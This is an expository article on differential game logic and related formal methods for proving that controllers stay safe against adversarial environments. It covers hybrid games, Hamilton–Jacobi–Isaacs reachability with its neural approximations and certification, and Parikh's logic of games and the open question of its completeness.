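# Differential game logic for controllers facing adversarial environments

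## Controllers, environments and games

Differential game logic (dGL) is a formal logic for proving that the controller of a physical system can reach its goal whatever other agents or the surroundings do. The controller might be software that brakes a car or a system that advises a pilot to climb. The goal is usually safety, meaning that a bad state, such as a collision, never occurs. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) sets out the logic by combining two older ones, differential dynamic logic (dL), which handles physical systems with no opponent, and Parikh's logic of games, which handles opponents but no physics.

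### A car behind another car

One car follows another in a single lane. Several times a second, the follower's computer and the lead car's driver each pick an acceleration. Until the next decision, each car's position changes at the rate of its speed, and its speed changes at the rate of its acceleration. This repeats for as long as the drive lasts. The designer of the follower wants to know that the cars never touch. In the lecture notes *Hybrid Systems & Games*, Platzer (2013) recalls a nearly identical student exercise, in which a robot on a highway had to stay safe whatever the robot in front chose.

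A test, on the road or in simulation, covers one starting situation and one sequence of accelerations by the lead car. If the lead car could only brake, coast or speed up, and chose ten times a second, ten seconds would contain 100 choices and 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A real car's acceleration can be any number in a range, and a drive has no fixed length, so no list of tests can cover every behaviour. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for proof tools, whose reasoning has to hold for uncountably many parameter values and moves, over arbitrarily many rounds.

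Tests are good at finding failures. Platzer's notes describe instructors steering a rogue robot against the students' controllers, and students learn more from a collision that the instructors provoke than from simulations that show only "fair-weather control". But passing tests does not rule out failures in untested behaviours, unless some further argument links those behaviours to the tested ones.

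A proof can cover all behaviours at once, but "all behaviours" is ambiguous when two cars are each choosing how to accelerate. The designer needs to prove that whatever the lead car does, the follower has a response that keeps the gap open. It is false that every combination of accelerations is safe, since the follower could drive into the lead car. Proving that some combination is safe is not enough, since that combination may depend on the lead car speeding away.

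The order in which the players choose also matters. Suppose one player picks d and another picks a, each either 1 or −1. The player picking a can always match d by choosing second, but no single a matches both values of d. In a drive, the two cars alternate moves, so the follower needs a move now that leaves it a good move after whatever the lead car does next, and so on indefinitely. It must choose without knowing the future. If it knew the lead car would brake in exactly nine seconds, it could safely keep a gap that would otherwise be too short.

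### Hybrid systems and hybrid programs

A hybrid system's state jumps at discrete moments and follows differential equations in between. The pair of cars and a heated room with a thermostat are both examples. In the room, the heater switches on or off instantly, and between switches the temperature changes according to the laws of heat.

dL describes such systems with hybrid programs, a small programming language that has differential equations among its statements. dGL reuses the same notation and adds players. The table gives the pieces and, in the last column, the decision that each leaves to a player whom the literature calls Angel.

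| Written | What happens | Angel's decision |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | Assignment: x jumps to the value of e | None |
| ?Q | Test: the run continues if Q is true; otherwise Angel loses at once | None |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Differential equation: x changes continuously, and Q must hold throughout | How long it runs |
| α; β | Sequence: first α, then β | None |
| α ∪ β | Choice: either α or β | Which one |
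| α∗ | Loop: α repeats a finite number of times, perhaps zero | When to stop |

The condition Q attached to a differential equation is its evolution domain. It is often used with a clock, where the equation t′ = 1 and the domain t ≤ T guarantee that a new decision comes after at most T seconds.

Let the follower have position x, speed v and acceleration a, and let the lead car have y, w and b. Suppose either car can only speed up at rate A or brake at rate B. The hybrid program for the drive is then:

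((a := A ∪ a := −B); (b := A ∪ b := −B); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, y′ = w, w′ = b, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})∗

This program is a sketch. A car that brakes for long enough in it starts reversing, so a usable model also keeps the speeds from going below zero. Both choices in the program use the same symbol, ∪. In *Hybrid Systems & Games*, slides for his textbook, Platzer notes that a hybrid system can express that choices exist, but not who makes them.

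### Players, strategies and winning regions

A hybrid game assigns each choice to one of two players, Angel and Demon. Demon has his own versions of Angel's moves: α ∩ β is a choice that Demon makes, α× is a loop that Demon repeats or stops, and a raised d after a differential equation gives him its duration. (All of these come from one operator, the dual operator, which swaps the players' roles.) With the follower as Angel and the lead car as Demon, the drive becomes:

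((a := A ∪ a := −B); (b := A ∩ b := −B); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, y′ = w, w′ = b, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}ᵈ)×

Neither driver decides when the next control decision occurs. Platzer's 2014 article recommends giving such choices to the opponent, because a player who doesn't control the timing has no reason to expect it to be favorable. Here, Demon therefore controls both the lead car and the timing of control decisions.

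The number of players a model needs depends on who controls the vehicles, not on how many vehicles there are. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) classes a model as a hybrid system if all the agents have the same goals and share one control, and as a game if two agents with different goals have separate controls. If a single platoon controller drives two lorries, neither would therefore need to be modelled as the other's Demon.

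A strategy is a rule that picks an option whenever its player has a choice. A winning strategy reaches the player's goal whatever the opponent does. A player's winning region is the set of states from which that player has a winning strategy. A follower one metre behind the lead car and 20 m/s faster is outside its winning region if its brakes manage 8 m/s², because it needs a gap of 25 metres to match the lead car's speed even when the lead car holds that speed. From some states further back, it can always avoid a collision. Platzer shows that the current state, the rest of the game and the goal are enough to determine a good move, so a winning strategy can ignore the past.

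The games of dGL have some further properties that the proofs rely on:

- They are zero-sum. One player wins exactly when the other loses, and there are no degrees of winning, so a near miss counts the same as a wide berth.
- They have perfect information. Each player knows the state and the moves so far.
- The players take turns, so at each step at most one of them decides.
- There are no draws. A player who has to move and has no legal move loses on the spot.
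- Each play ends after finitely many steps, but no bound on their number exists in advance.

Chess has most of the properties listed above, except that it allows draws. Real drivers, unlike chess players, don't take turns, but a model has to have one of them choose first. In the game above, the follower chooses before the lead car. If the follower has a strategy that wins despite this disadvantage, it also wins when both choose at the same time, so the ordering is conservative.

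### What the diamond and the box mean

A game in dGL sets the rules but not the goal, which comes from the formula containing the game. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P means that Angel has a strategy in the game α to reach a state satisfying P, whatever Demon does. The box formula [α]P means that Demon has such a strategy, whatever Angel does. Each player controls the same choices in both formulas.

The copying game from earlier gives a one-line example. The formula

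⟨(d := 1 ∩ d := −1); (a := 1 ∪ a := −1)⟩ a = d

is true, since Demon picks d first and Angel copies it. With a box in place of the diamond the formula is false: now Demon is the one trying to make the numbers equal, and Angel, who moves last, picks the opposite. Demon needs the last move, as in

[(a := 1 ∪ a := −1); (d := 1 ∩ d := −1)] a = d

which is true.

The order of choices also matters when a game includes physical motion. In an example from Platzer's slides, Demon and Angel push a cart, each with strength 2 to the left or the right. In every round Demon chooses his push first and Angel responds with hers, and the cart accelerates by the sum of the two. Angel also controls how long each push lasts, up to one time unit, and how many rounds there are.

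Angel wants the cart at least 10 units from the origin, on either side. She wins by copying Demon's push once to get the cart moving, then always pushing in the direction of travel. If the cart starts at rest at the origin, it has speed 4 and position ±2 after the first time unit. From then on, Demon can at most cancel her pushes, so the cart keeps rolling and reaches distance 10 by the end of the third time unit. If Angel had to push first in each round, Demon could cancel every push and keep the cart at the origin.

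The key claim about the two cars is a diamond formula containing the car game, with the goal x < y, which means that the follower's front is still behind the lead car's back. The formula checks the goal only when the game ends, but this is enough because Demon decides when the motion and the loop stop. If the cars touched at any instant, he would end the game then and win. With a Demonic loop, a condition on the final state must therefore hold at every moment, and *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop as a model of a control loop that must stay safe forever.

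dL uses the same brackets with a simpler reading. There the box [α]P means that P is true after all runs of the program α, and the diamond ⟨α⟩P that P is true after some run. The two readings agree wherever both apply. In a program without Demon's operators Angel makes all the choices, and "Demon has a strategy" can only mean that P holds wherever her choices lead. Runs that fail a test drop out of dL's box, and in the game they count as wins for Demon, which comes to the same thing.

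Much work on driving needs only dL's box modality. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for self-driving cars, uses it for safety. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) treats a car's unpredictable surroundings as unresolved choices in the program, so a proof has to cover every choice. This works well for an existing controller, because its decision rule goes into the program and only the other road users' choices stay open.

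It works less well for asking whether any safe controller exists. According to the 2013 notes, the choices in a hybrid system all make a diamond formula easier to satisfy and a box formula harder, because a box formula must hold however those choices are made. If the follower's choices were left open, they would count against the follower just as the lead car's do. Stacking brackets, as in [α]⟨β⟩[γ]⟨δ⟩P, lets the two sides alternate, but only for as many turns as there are brackets. A drive has no fixed number of turns, so dGL adds loops in which both players can make choices.

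### Which player is the controller

The logic does not fix which player represents the controller, and papers choose differently. Kabra and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, let Angel make the controller's decisions and Demon the environment's, so their safety claims are diamond formulas. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, reverse the roles for a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Demon plays the protected aircraft, so they express the existence of a winning strategy for its pilot as a box formula. The 2014 article analyses an example with two robots, WALL·E and EVE, from each side in turn.

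The bracket around a game usually shows whose winning strategy is meant, with a diamond for Angel's and a box for Demon's. A box formula can be translated mechanically into a diamond formula, because [α]P is equivalent to the diamond formula for the same game with the players' roles swapped. From here on, Angel is the controller and Demon the environment unless stated otherwise.

### Opponents that are real and opponents that are assumed

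Platzer distinguishes true competition from analytic competition. In true competition, such as robot football or a pursuer chasing an evader, the opponent really is trying to win. Analytic competition doesn't require anyone to be hostile, because the analyst assumes an opponent to study the worst case. This applies to two robots that don't know each other's objectives. If WALL·E knows neither EVE's program nor her goal, the only safe assumption is that she might do anything within her physical capabilities.

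The lead car belongs there too. Its driver doesn't want a collision, but the follower doesn't know the driver's plans. Cleaveland and colleagues similarly note that the pilot of a real intruder aircraft will not try to collide but decides independently, perhaps in confusion, and may pick a manoeuvre that clashes with one's own. Platzer's textbook chapter *Hybrid Systems & Games* (2018) notes that agents with a common goal may still act differently because they perceive the world differently.

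Demon can represent uncertain timing rather than an agent. In a 2026 case study by Kabra and colleagues, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, but can add animals only when funding arrives, at unpredictable intervals. Demon chooses the length of each interval. If neither population starts above its equilibrium level, and both equilibrium levels are above the minimums, Angel wins by adding animals until both populations reach equilibrium. The populations then stay constant however long Demon waits.

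The mathematics is the same whether the opponent is hostile or only assumed to be, but the result means something different. The worst case is a forecast of what a competent pursuer will do, but only a precaution against an ordinary driver. Butte argues that zero-sum assumptions give overly conservative results when the players share a safety goal and could coordinate. In both cases, the opponent can do only what the rules of the game allow. In the car game, the lead car can brake no harder than rate B. If it hits a wall and stops faster than that, the model no longer applies, and a proof about the game gives the follower no guarantee.

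## Pursuit games and the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, from the 1950s

In the car game above, the drivers take turns and cannot change their accelerations until the next round, but a missile and the aircraft it chases can both steer at every instant. About sixty years before dGL, the American mathematician Rufus Isaacs began to analyse these continuous contests, which he named differential games. His work led to a partial differential equation whose solution determines the states from which a controller can stay safe.

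### A missile and an aircraft that dodges

In 1948 Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, which then worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force. By his own account, quoted in O'Connor and Robertson's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* (University of St Andrews), his colleagues kept proposing and discarding guidance schemes for a missile. The missile could fly a collision course or keep the target at a constant bearing, but for each scheme someone could think of a manoeuvre that made the missile miss. Isaacs concluded that nobody could find the best way to pursue without also finding the best way to evade.

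Rufus Isaacs's first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), included a game in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park, and the pedestrian can only hope to hold out until rescued. In another, a police car chases a slower fugitive through a grid of streets but may not turn left. His colleagues were enthusiastic at first but came to call the work "Too hard" and "Not rigorous", and a mathematical journal rejected the paper. Isaacs later called its treatment of continuous games "crude and a bit erroneous". He left RAND in 1954. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003), he summarised the theory in four internal memoranda that winter and published none of it outside RAND until his book *Differential games* (1965).

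Isaacs distinguished games of kind, which have a yes-or-no outcome such as whether the pursuer ever catches the evader, from games of degree, which have a numerical outcome such as the time until capture. Safety is a game of kind, and its solution divides the state space into a capturable region and a safe one. The border between them is a barrier, a surface that each player can stop the state from crossing in one direction. Isaacs constructed barriers by working backward from the edge of the capture set.

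Bernhard (2015) reports in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that mathematicians have since proved that, in nearly all pursuit games of interest, every starting state is either capturable or safe. dGL has a similar property, determinacy, meaning that exactly one of the two players can win from any state.

### The value function and its equation

Drawing a barrier by hand takes ingenuity for each new game. The modern method turns the game of kind into a game of degree and solves an equation for the latter.

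Let the state x follow x′ = f(x, u, d), where the controller picks u and the opponent picks d at every instant. A function g that is positive outside the collision set and zero or negative inside it measures the safety margin. The value function V(x, T) is the smallest margin over the next T seconds when the controller tries to maximize that number and the opponent tries to minimize it. The opponent can force a collision within T seconds from the states where V(x, T) ≤ 0. The literature calls this set of states the backward reachable set or tube.

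Isaacs's "tenet of transition", which control theorists know as Bellman's optimality principle, relates V at one time to V slightly later. Playing well for T + δ seconds means playing well for δ seconds and then playing well for T seconds from wherever that leads. This suggests

V(x, T + δ) ≈ max over u of min over d of V(x + δ f(x, u, d), T).

Used alone, this rule would measure the margin only at the end of the game, so it would miss a collision if the controller passed through the collision set and left it before then. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, prevent this by letting the opponent slow or freeze the motion. The opponent freezes the state as soon as a collision happens. Demon's control over when the motion stops has the same effect in the car game.

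For a small δ, the change in V is approximately δ times the slope of V in the direction of motion. The opponent can also choose no motion, and so no change. Letting δ shrink gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) equation:

∂V/∂T = min{0, H(x, ∇V)}, with V(x, 0) = g(x),

where H(x, p) = max over u of min over d of p · f(x, u, d).

H is the fastest rate at which the controller can increase the margin while the opponent resists. If H is positive, the opponent prefers to freeze, so V never rises as T grows. The opponent can also react to the controller's present input, but not its future ones, which makes the formula conservative.

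### A worked example

Let r be the distance between a vehicle and an obstacle, with r′ = u + d. The controller picks u in [−1, 1], the opponent picks d in [−D, D], and a collision occurs when r ≤ 1. The margin is g(r) = r − 1.

If V has slope p, the controller can raise V's rate of change by |p| and the opponent can lower it by D|p|, so H = (1 − D)|p|.

If D = 2, then H = −|p| and the solution is V = r − 1 − T, which has slope 1 in r and decreases at rate 1 in T. The unsafe set after T seconds is therefore r ≤ 1 + T. A vehicle that starts at distance 6 can stay safe for just under five seconds, and the unsafe set eventually reaches every distance.

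When D = 0.5, H is 0.5|p|, which is never negative, so V stays at r − 1 and the unsafe set stays at r ≤ 1 for every T. Without the min with zero, the solution would be r − 1 + T/2. After one second, a vehicle at distance 0.8 would then count as safe because it can get out again, although it has already collided.

V also gives the players' best moves. It increases with r in both cases, so the controller's best input is u = 1, directly away from the obstacle, and the opponent's is d = −D. With D = 0.5, the controller needs this input only at the border and can use any input further out, which is why engineers use V as a safety filter for learned policies.

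### Why the equation needs viscosity solutions

The example is unusually smooth. Suppose instead that a particle drifts in a corridor with x′ = d, where d is in [−1, 1], and collides when x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 10. The margin is the distance to the nearer end, so V is min(x, 10 − x) − T. At x = 5 the slope of V jumps from 1 to −1, so V has no gradient there and the equation makes no sense at that point.

Ignoring the kinks lets in false solutions. If both ends of the corridor are removed, so that there are no obstacles, and the margin is set to 1 everywhere, the true value is V = 1 forever. But the function W = min(1, 1 + |x| − T) also starts at 1 and satisfies the HJI equation everywhere except at its kinks. W reaches zero at x = 0 when T = 1, which would wrongly imply that the particle can hit an obstacle.

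A viscosity solution is a continuous function that satisfies the equation where it is smooth and passes a test at its kinks. Any smooth function that touches it from above must satisfy ∂V/∂T ≤ min{0, H} at the point of contact, and any that touches it from below must satisfy the opposite inequality. W fails this test at x = 0, where the smooth function 1 − T touches it from below. That function falls at rate 1, but its slope in x is zero, so the second inequality does not allow it to fall.

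Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions developed viscosity solutions in the early 1980s, and Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis applied them to differential games in 1984. Bernhard notes that, under suitable regularity conditions, the value of a game of finite duration is the only bounded, uniformly continuous viscosity solution of its Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. In *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015), Platzer cites the decades this development took as a reason for care about soundness in the field.

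Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the 2005 theorem lacks a condition. In their counterexample, a point moves with x₁′ = a + b and x₂′ = 1, and the controller must keep it from hitting the origin. The controller chooses a from [−1, 1], and the opponent chooses b to be either −1 or 1. From some starting points, the opponent can force the point arbitrarily close to the origin but cannot make it hit. The value at those starting points is zero, which the 2005 theorem counts as a win for the opponent, although the controller wins.

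The missing condition is that, for each state and controller input, the velocities available to the opponent form a convex set. It holds in the worked example because d ranges over an interval. The counterexample affects only states whose value is zero, and Hirsch and colleagues don't consider the problem an immediate concern for practitioners.

### Two aircraft on a grid

Mitchell and colleagues solve the equation numerically. They store V at the points of a grid over the state space, estimate its slopes from neighbouring points, and step through time until the unsafe set has grown as far as required.

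Mitchell and colleagues' main example has two vehicles with fixed speeds and limited turning rates, one trying to come within a set distance of the other. Only the relative position and heading matter, so the state has three dimensions. For identical vehicles, an analytic solution already existed. They compared their result with about 240,000 points on the exact boundary and found a largest error of about one grid cell and an average error below 3% of a cell.

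They then applied the model to air traffic. Controllers in the United States must keep high-altitude aircraft five nautical miles apart, so the researchers treated each pair as two games, with each aircraft as the pursuer in one of them. They ran about 1,600 cases with data from the control centre for northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, which is good evidence that the unsafe set is about the right size for this traffic. However, the model covers only horizontal motion, and in the conflict they describe in detail, the air traffic controller sent one aircraft lower.

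The scheme is designed for accuracy, but it can still overestimate or underestimate the unsafe set, so a state just outside the computed set may be unsafe. Mitchell and colleagues mention other schemes, based on viability theory, that guarantee the direction of the error but give a coarser boundary.

The larger obstacle is the number of dimensions. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. In 2005, problems with up to three dimensions ran interactively, and four or five were slow but feasible. Bernhard, writing in 2013, put the practical limit for solving differential games at three or four dimensions, apart from special cases with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. To get around this limit, *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections* (Mitchell and Tomlin, 2002) proposed projecting the unsafe set onto several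 spaces of lower dimension. Projection can only enlarge the unsafe set, so it never labels an unsafe state as safe, but it may enlarge the set too much to be useful.

### Neural networks in place of the grid

In 2021 Somil Bansal and Tomlin introduced DeepReach, which can handle more dimensions because it replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. Training reduces the residual, the difference between the two sides of the HJI equation, at sampled points. But in practice the residual doesn't vanish over the whole domain, and *ConDR* (2026) points out that the network equals the true value function only if it does.

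A network with a small residual can still label unsafe states safe. Suppose that training on the worked example with D = 2 ends with the function r − 1 − 0.9T. The two sides of the equation then differ by only 0.1 everywhere. But at T = 10 seconds, the learned border is at r = 10 and the true one is at r = 11, so the network labels a vehicle at r = 10.5 safe when the opponent can force a collision.

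*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) deals with this by proving a bound on the residual across the domain of interest, which gives certified outer and inner approximations of the reachable set. In the example, a proved bound of 0.1 limits the error in V after ten seconds to 1. Treating every state with a learned value of 1 or less as unsafe moves the border to r = 11, its correct position.

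A statistical check takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which calibrates an error margin on sampled cases. At a confidence level the user chooses, at most a fraction ε of the states still labelled safe are actually unsafe. This bound applies to states drawn at random. It is much less reassuring if an adversary can choose the starting state, since the adversary would choose from that fraction.

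*ConDR* instead trains the network towards a subsolution, a function that stays below the true value. If it does so everywhere, every state labelled safe is safe, and the only drawback is that the controller can't use some of the safe space. Training on a finite sample of points can't guarantee that the function stays below the true value everywhere without a further proof. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) takes the same approach for scenes with many disk-shaped obstacles. Replacing two disks with one that covers both can lower the computed margin but never raise it.

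*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also uses a formal verifier during training. The verifier searches for states where a candidate certificate fails, and these become new training data. Scattered counterexamples correct the network only locally, so the method explores the state space more systematically. The certificate applies to a system with a fixed control policy, so it doesn't show whether a better policy could win from more states.

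### HJI reachability and dGL compared

| | HJI reachability | dGL |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A value for every state, and the unsafe set for a time T | A proof that a player wins from every state that meets a stated condition |
| Exactness | Exact in theory; grids and networks introduce errors | Exact for the model, but the condition may leave out winnable states |
| Dimension | Grid cost grows exponentially; networks scale better but need certifying | No grid, but the arithmetic gets harder with more variables |
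| Parameters | Usually fixed numbers | Symbols |
| Discrete choices | Extensions to hybrid systems exist | Part of the language |
| Automation | High, once the model and the collision set are fixed | Someone, or a search program, has to find invariants |
| Control | Optimal inputs from the slope of V | A winning strategy, not necessarily an optimal one |

The 2014 version of dGL can't express the worked example exactly, because its players cannot steer while a differential equation runs. (Platzer's 2015 extension allows this, and proves safety with differential game invariants.) A version with turns is easy to write:

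r > 1 ∧ 0 ≤ D ≤ U → ⟨((u := U ∪ u := −U); (d := D ∩ d := −D); t := 0; {r′ = u + d, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε}ᵈ)×⟩ r > 1

Angel wins by always choosing u := U. Then r never decreases, whatever Demon does, so r > 1 is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and Angel can restore it in every round. This argument covers every U, every D up to U, every reaction time ε and a drive of any length, while a grid computation would cover one pair of values for U and D. Mitchell and colleagues had to prepare separate unsafe sets for different aircraft parameters. Making a parameter an extra state variable avoids that but adds a dimension to the grid. They could also let the opponent control an unknown parameter, but the opponent could then change it from one instant to the next, which they consider possibly too pessimistic for a constant such as mass.

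Grid computation has an advantage when the safe region has a complicated shape. In the two-aircraft game, the region's border is a curved surface with sharp edges. A dGL proof needs a formula for some region on the safe side of that border, while a grid computation finds the safe region without anyone guessing its shape. The grid computation also identifies the states from which the opponent can win. A dGL proof that the controller wins from one region doesn't cover the states outside it, and showing that the opponent wins from those states would take a separate proof.

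Platzer argues for the logical approach because getting a formal proof from a numerical solution would require a PDE solver with formally verified error bounds, which he calls "quite a formidable challenge". Invariants don't need a PDE solver and work for unbounded time. CARe also avoids verifying the solver. It bounds a network's residual, which checks the finished solution rather than the program that produced it.

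The optimal input depends on the slope of V, and Bernhard warns that a numerical approximation can converge to the right values even when its slopes do not converge. A computed V may therefore place the border almost correctly but give the wrong manoeuvre there.

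## Parikh's logic of games, from 1983

Isaacs and his successors analysed each new game with a new calculation. In 1983 the logician Rohit Parikh introduced a logic in which small games combine into larger ones, much as instructions combine into programs. *The Logic of Games and its Applications* (1985) gives his fuller account. dGL takes its game operators from Parikh's logic.

### From programs to games

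Parikh started from propositional dynamic logic (PDL), which Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner had developed in the 1970s for reasoning about programs. PDL programs are built from atomic programs, which have names but no internal structure, using sequence, choice, loops and tests. As in dL, the diamond means "after some run" and the box means "after all runs".

Parikh noticed that these ways of joining programs also make sense for games, and that a program is a game in which only one player moves. To bring in the other player he added one operator, the dual, which swaps the players' roles. The whole syntax fits on two lines:

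- Formulas: p, ¬P, P ∨ Q, ⟨α⟩P
- Games: g, α; β, α ∪ β, α∗, ?P, αᵈ

The letter p stands for an atomic proposition and g for an atomic game. Demon's choice and Demon's loop are abbreviations:

α ∩ β = (αᵈ ∪ βᵈ)ᵈ and α× = ((αᵈ)∗)ᵈ.

In the definition of α ∩ β, the outer dual gives Angel's choice to Demon. It also swaps the players inside α and β, so the inner duals swap them back.

### Why a relation cannot describe a game

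PDL treats a program as a relation, meaning a set of pairs of a starting state and a possible end state. This is too little information about a game. Suppose that a robot, played by Angel, chooses one of two corridors, and a gatekeeper, played by Demon, then opens one of the two doors at the end. The left corridor leads to rooms 1 and 2, and the right one to rooms 2 and 3. If gᵢ moves the robot into room i, the game is

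(g₁ ∩ g₂) ∪ (g₂ ∩ g₃).

A relation would record only that the robot can end up in any of the three rooms. The same relation would describe a game in which the robot picks any room it likes, and one in which the gatekeeper does. But the robot's powers are different in each of these games. In the corridor game they are:

| Goal | Can the robot force it? |
|---|---|
| Room 1, room 2 or room 3 alone | No |
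| Room 1 or 2 | Yes, by going left |
| Room 2 or 3 | Yes, by going right |
| Room 1 or 3 | No, since the gatekeeper can always open room 2 |

Let P mean that the robot is in room 1 and Q that it is in room 2. Then ⟨α⟩(P ∨ Q) is true, but ⟨α⟩P and ⟨α⟩Q are both false, because the gatekeeper decides which room the robot ends up in. In PDL, ⟨α⟩(P ∨ Q) implies that ⟨α⟩P or ⟨α⟩Q is true, because any run that ends with P ∨ Q true ends with P true or Q true.

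PDL's box has a similar property for "and": if [α]P and [α]Q are true, so is [α](P ∧ Q). The robot's powers don't have this property either, because it can force "room 1 or 2" and "room 2 or 3" but not both together, which would mean forcing room 2. So neither the diamond nor the box of any relation matches this game.

One property of PDL's modalities does survive: making the goal larger never makes it harder to win. Parikh therefore defined a game as a function from goal sets to winning regions that respects this property. If ρ(α)(X) is the set of states from which Angel can win α with goal X, the functions for compound games are:

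| Game | Winning region for the goal X |
|---|---|
| α; β | ρ(α)(ρ(β)(X)) |
| α ∪ β | ρ(α)(X) together with ρ(β)(X) |
| ?P | The states of X where P is true |
| αᵈ | The states outside ρ(α)(not X) |
| α∗ | The smallest set Y that contains X and all of ρ(α)(Y) |

To win a sequence α; β, Angel needs to finish α in a state from which she can win β. The line for αᵈ assumes determinacy. Angel plays Demon's part in α, and by definition she can win with goal X from exactly those states where the other player cannot force an outcome outside X.

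Relations can still describe games if the state space is larger. Parikh split a game into two moves. Angel picks a set of outcomes that she can force, and Demon then picks one outcome from that set. Each set of states must therefore also count as a state, so the corridor game grows from four states (the start and three rooms) to 4 + 2⁴ = 20. This construction let him translate game logic into the modal μ-calculus, a logic that already had a decision procedure. A computer can therefore decide whether any formula of game logic is valid, meaning true in every state of every model.

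### Loops and the modal μ-calculus

Outside a loop, the dual adds little, since ⟨αᵈ⟩P is equivalent to ¬⟨α⟩¬P and two negations can replace it. Inside a loop they can't. Consider a pile of stones from which two players take turns to remove one or two, and a player who cannot move loses. If a is the atomic game of removing one or two stones, Angel can win by moving first exactly where this formula is true:

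⟨(a; aᵈ)∗⟩ false

The goal "false" is never true, so Angel loses if she stops the loop, and the rules don't let her continue forever. She can therefore win only if Demon runs out of moves. The definition of α∗ gives her winning region step by step. She wins from 1 or 2 stones by taking them all, and from 4 or 5 by leaving 3, because Demon then has to leave 1 or 2. Continuing in this way adds every number of stones that is not a multiple of 3.

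Parikh suspected that even PDL with an extra operator for infinite runs cannot express a formula of this kind, in which one player drives the other into a dead end. Moshe Vardi later proved this.

Dexter Kozen's modal μ-calculus uses recursion instead of compound programs or games. The formula μX.F(X) stands for the smallest set of states X that satisfies X = F(X), and νX.F(X) stands for the largest. The stones formula becomes μX.⟨a⟩[a]X. As a rough guide, μ suits goals a player must reach in finitely many steps, and ν suits conditions that must hold forever, as in a Demonic loop.

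Logicians measure the difficulty of a μ-calculus formula by how many times μ and ν alternate in nested recursions that depend on each other. PDL and the common temporal logics stay at low levels of this hierarchy, but game logic reaches every level because Angel's and Demon's loops can be nested inside each other to any depth. Dietmar Berwanger proved this using parity games, in which every position has a number and the winner of an infinite play depends on whether the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even or odd. For any fixed range of numbers, a formula of game logic can define the positions from which a given player wins.

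Game logic is nevertheless strictly weaker than the μ-calculus. It translates into μ-calculus formulas with only two recursion variables, and about twenty years after Parikh's paper, Berwanger and Giacomo Lenzi proved that the μ-calculus can express more with additional variables. A variable can jump back to any recursion that encloses it, whereas a loop in game logic can only repeat or stop. *Complete Game Logic with Sabotage* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2024) discusses whether game logic can express everything that two variables can, which was still unknown at the time.

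### The completeness question

A proof calculus is sound if it proves only valid formulas and complete if it proves all of them. Parikh proposed these axioms, along with the ordinary laws of propositional logic:

- ⟨α; β⟩P ↔ ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩P
- ⟨α ∪ β⟩P ↔ ⟨α⟩P ∨ ⟨β⟩P
- ⟨?Q⟩P ↔ Q ∧ P
- ⟨α∗⟩P ↔ P ∨ ⟨α⟩⟨α∗⟩P
- ⟨αᵈ⟩P ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬P

The calculus also has three rules. Modus ponens derives Q from P and P → Q. Monotonicity derives ⟨α⟩P → ⟨α⟩Q from P → Q. The loop rule, which Parikh called bar induction, derives ⟨α∗⟩P → P from ⟨α⟩P → P. In other words, if Angel can reach P in one round only from states where P is already true, then the same holds for any number of rounds.

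Without the axiom for the dual, the calculus is PDL's minus the law that lets ⟨α⟩ distribute over "or". Parikh proved that this calculus is complete for games without the dual operator and conjectured that adding the dual axiom makes it complete for all games. Later work proved the conjecture for games with duals but no loops. The usual completeness proof for PDL builds a finite model by merging states that agree on a finite list of formulas, but this merging fails in the full logic.

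Enqvist, Hansen and colleagues (2019) announced a proof of the full conjecture in *Completeness for Game Logic*. They translated a valid game formula into the μ-calculus, took a proof of the translation in a system called Clo, and converted that proof in four stages into one that uses only Parikh's axioms and rules. The argument depends on Clo being complete, a result Bahareh Afshari and Graham Leigh published in 2017.

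That result is false. *A note on the incompleteness of Afshari & Leigh's system Clo* (Kloibhofer, 2023) gives two μ-calculus formulas such that every state satisfies at least one of them, and shows that Clo cannot prove this. A Clo proof is a finite tree in which a branch can end when it returns to an earlier line, provided that labels on the formulas show that the right recursion has made progress in between. In every attempt to prove Kloibhofer's example, some branch returns with the labels on the wrong formulas.

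The counterexample removes the 2019 proof's starting point but doesn't refute Parikh's conjecture, because it shows only that Clo can't prove the formula, not that Parikh's calculus can't. Kloibhofer lists the completeness of Parikh's calculus as once again an open question. Hansen, who had worked on the 2019 proof, and Poiger still described it as open in *Many-valued coalgebraic dynamic logics* (December 2025).

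Abou El Wafa and Platzer found a way around the gap by extending the logic. In game logic with sabotage, Angel can play ∼a to claim the atomic game a for herself. From then on Demon loses if he tries to play a, while Angel simply skips it, until Demon claims a for himself. In their example, Demon sabotages one of two bridges and Angel then chooses one to cross:

(∼aᵈ ∩ ∼bᵈ); (a ∪ b)

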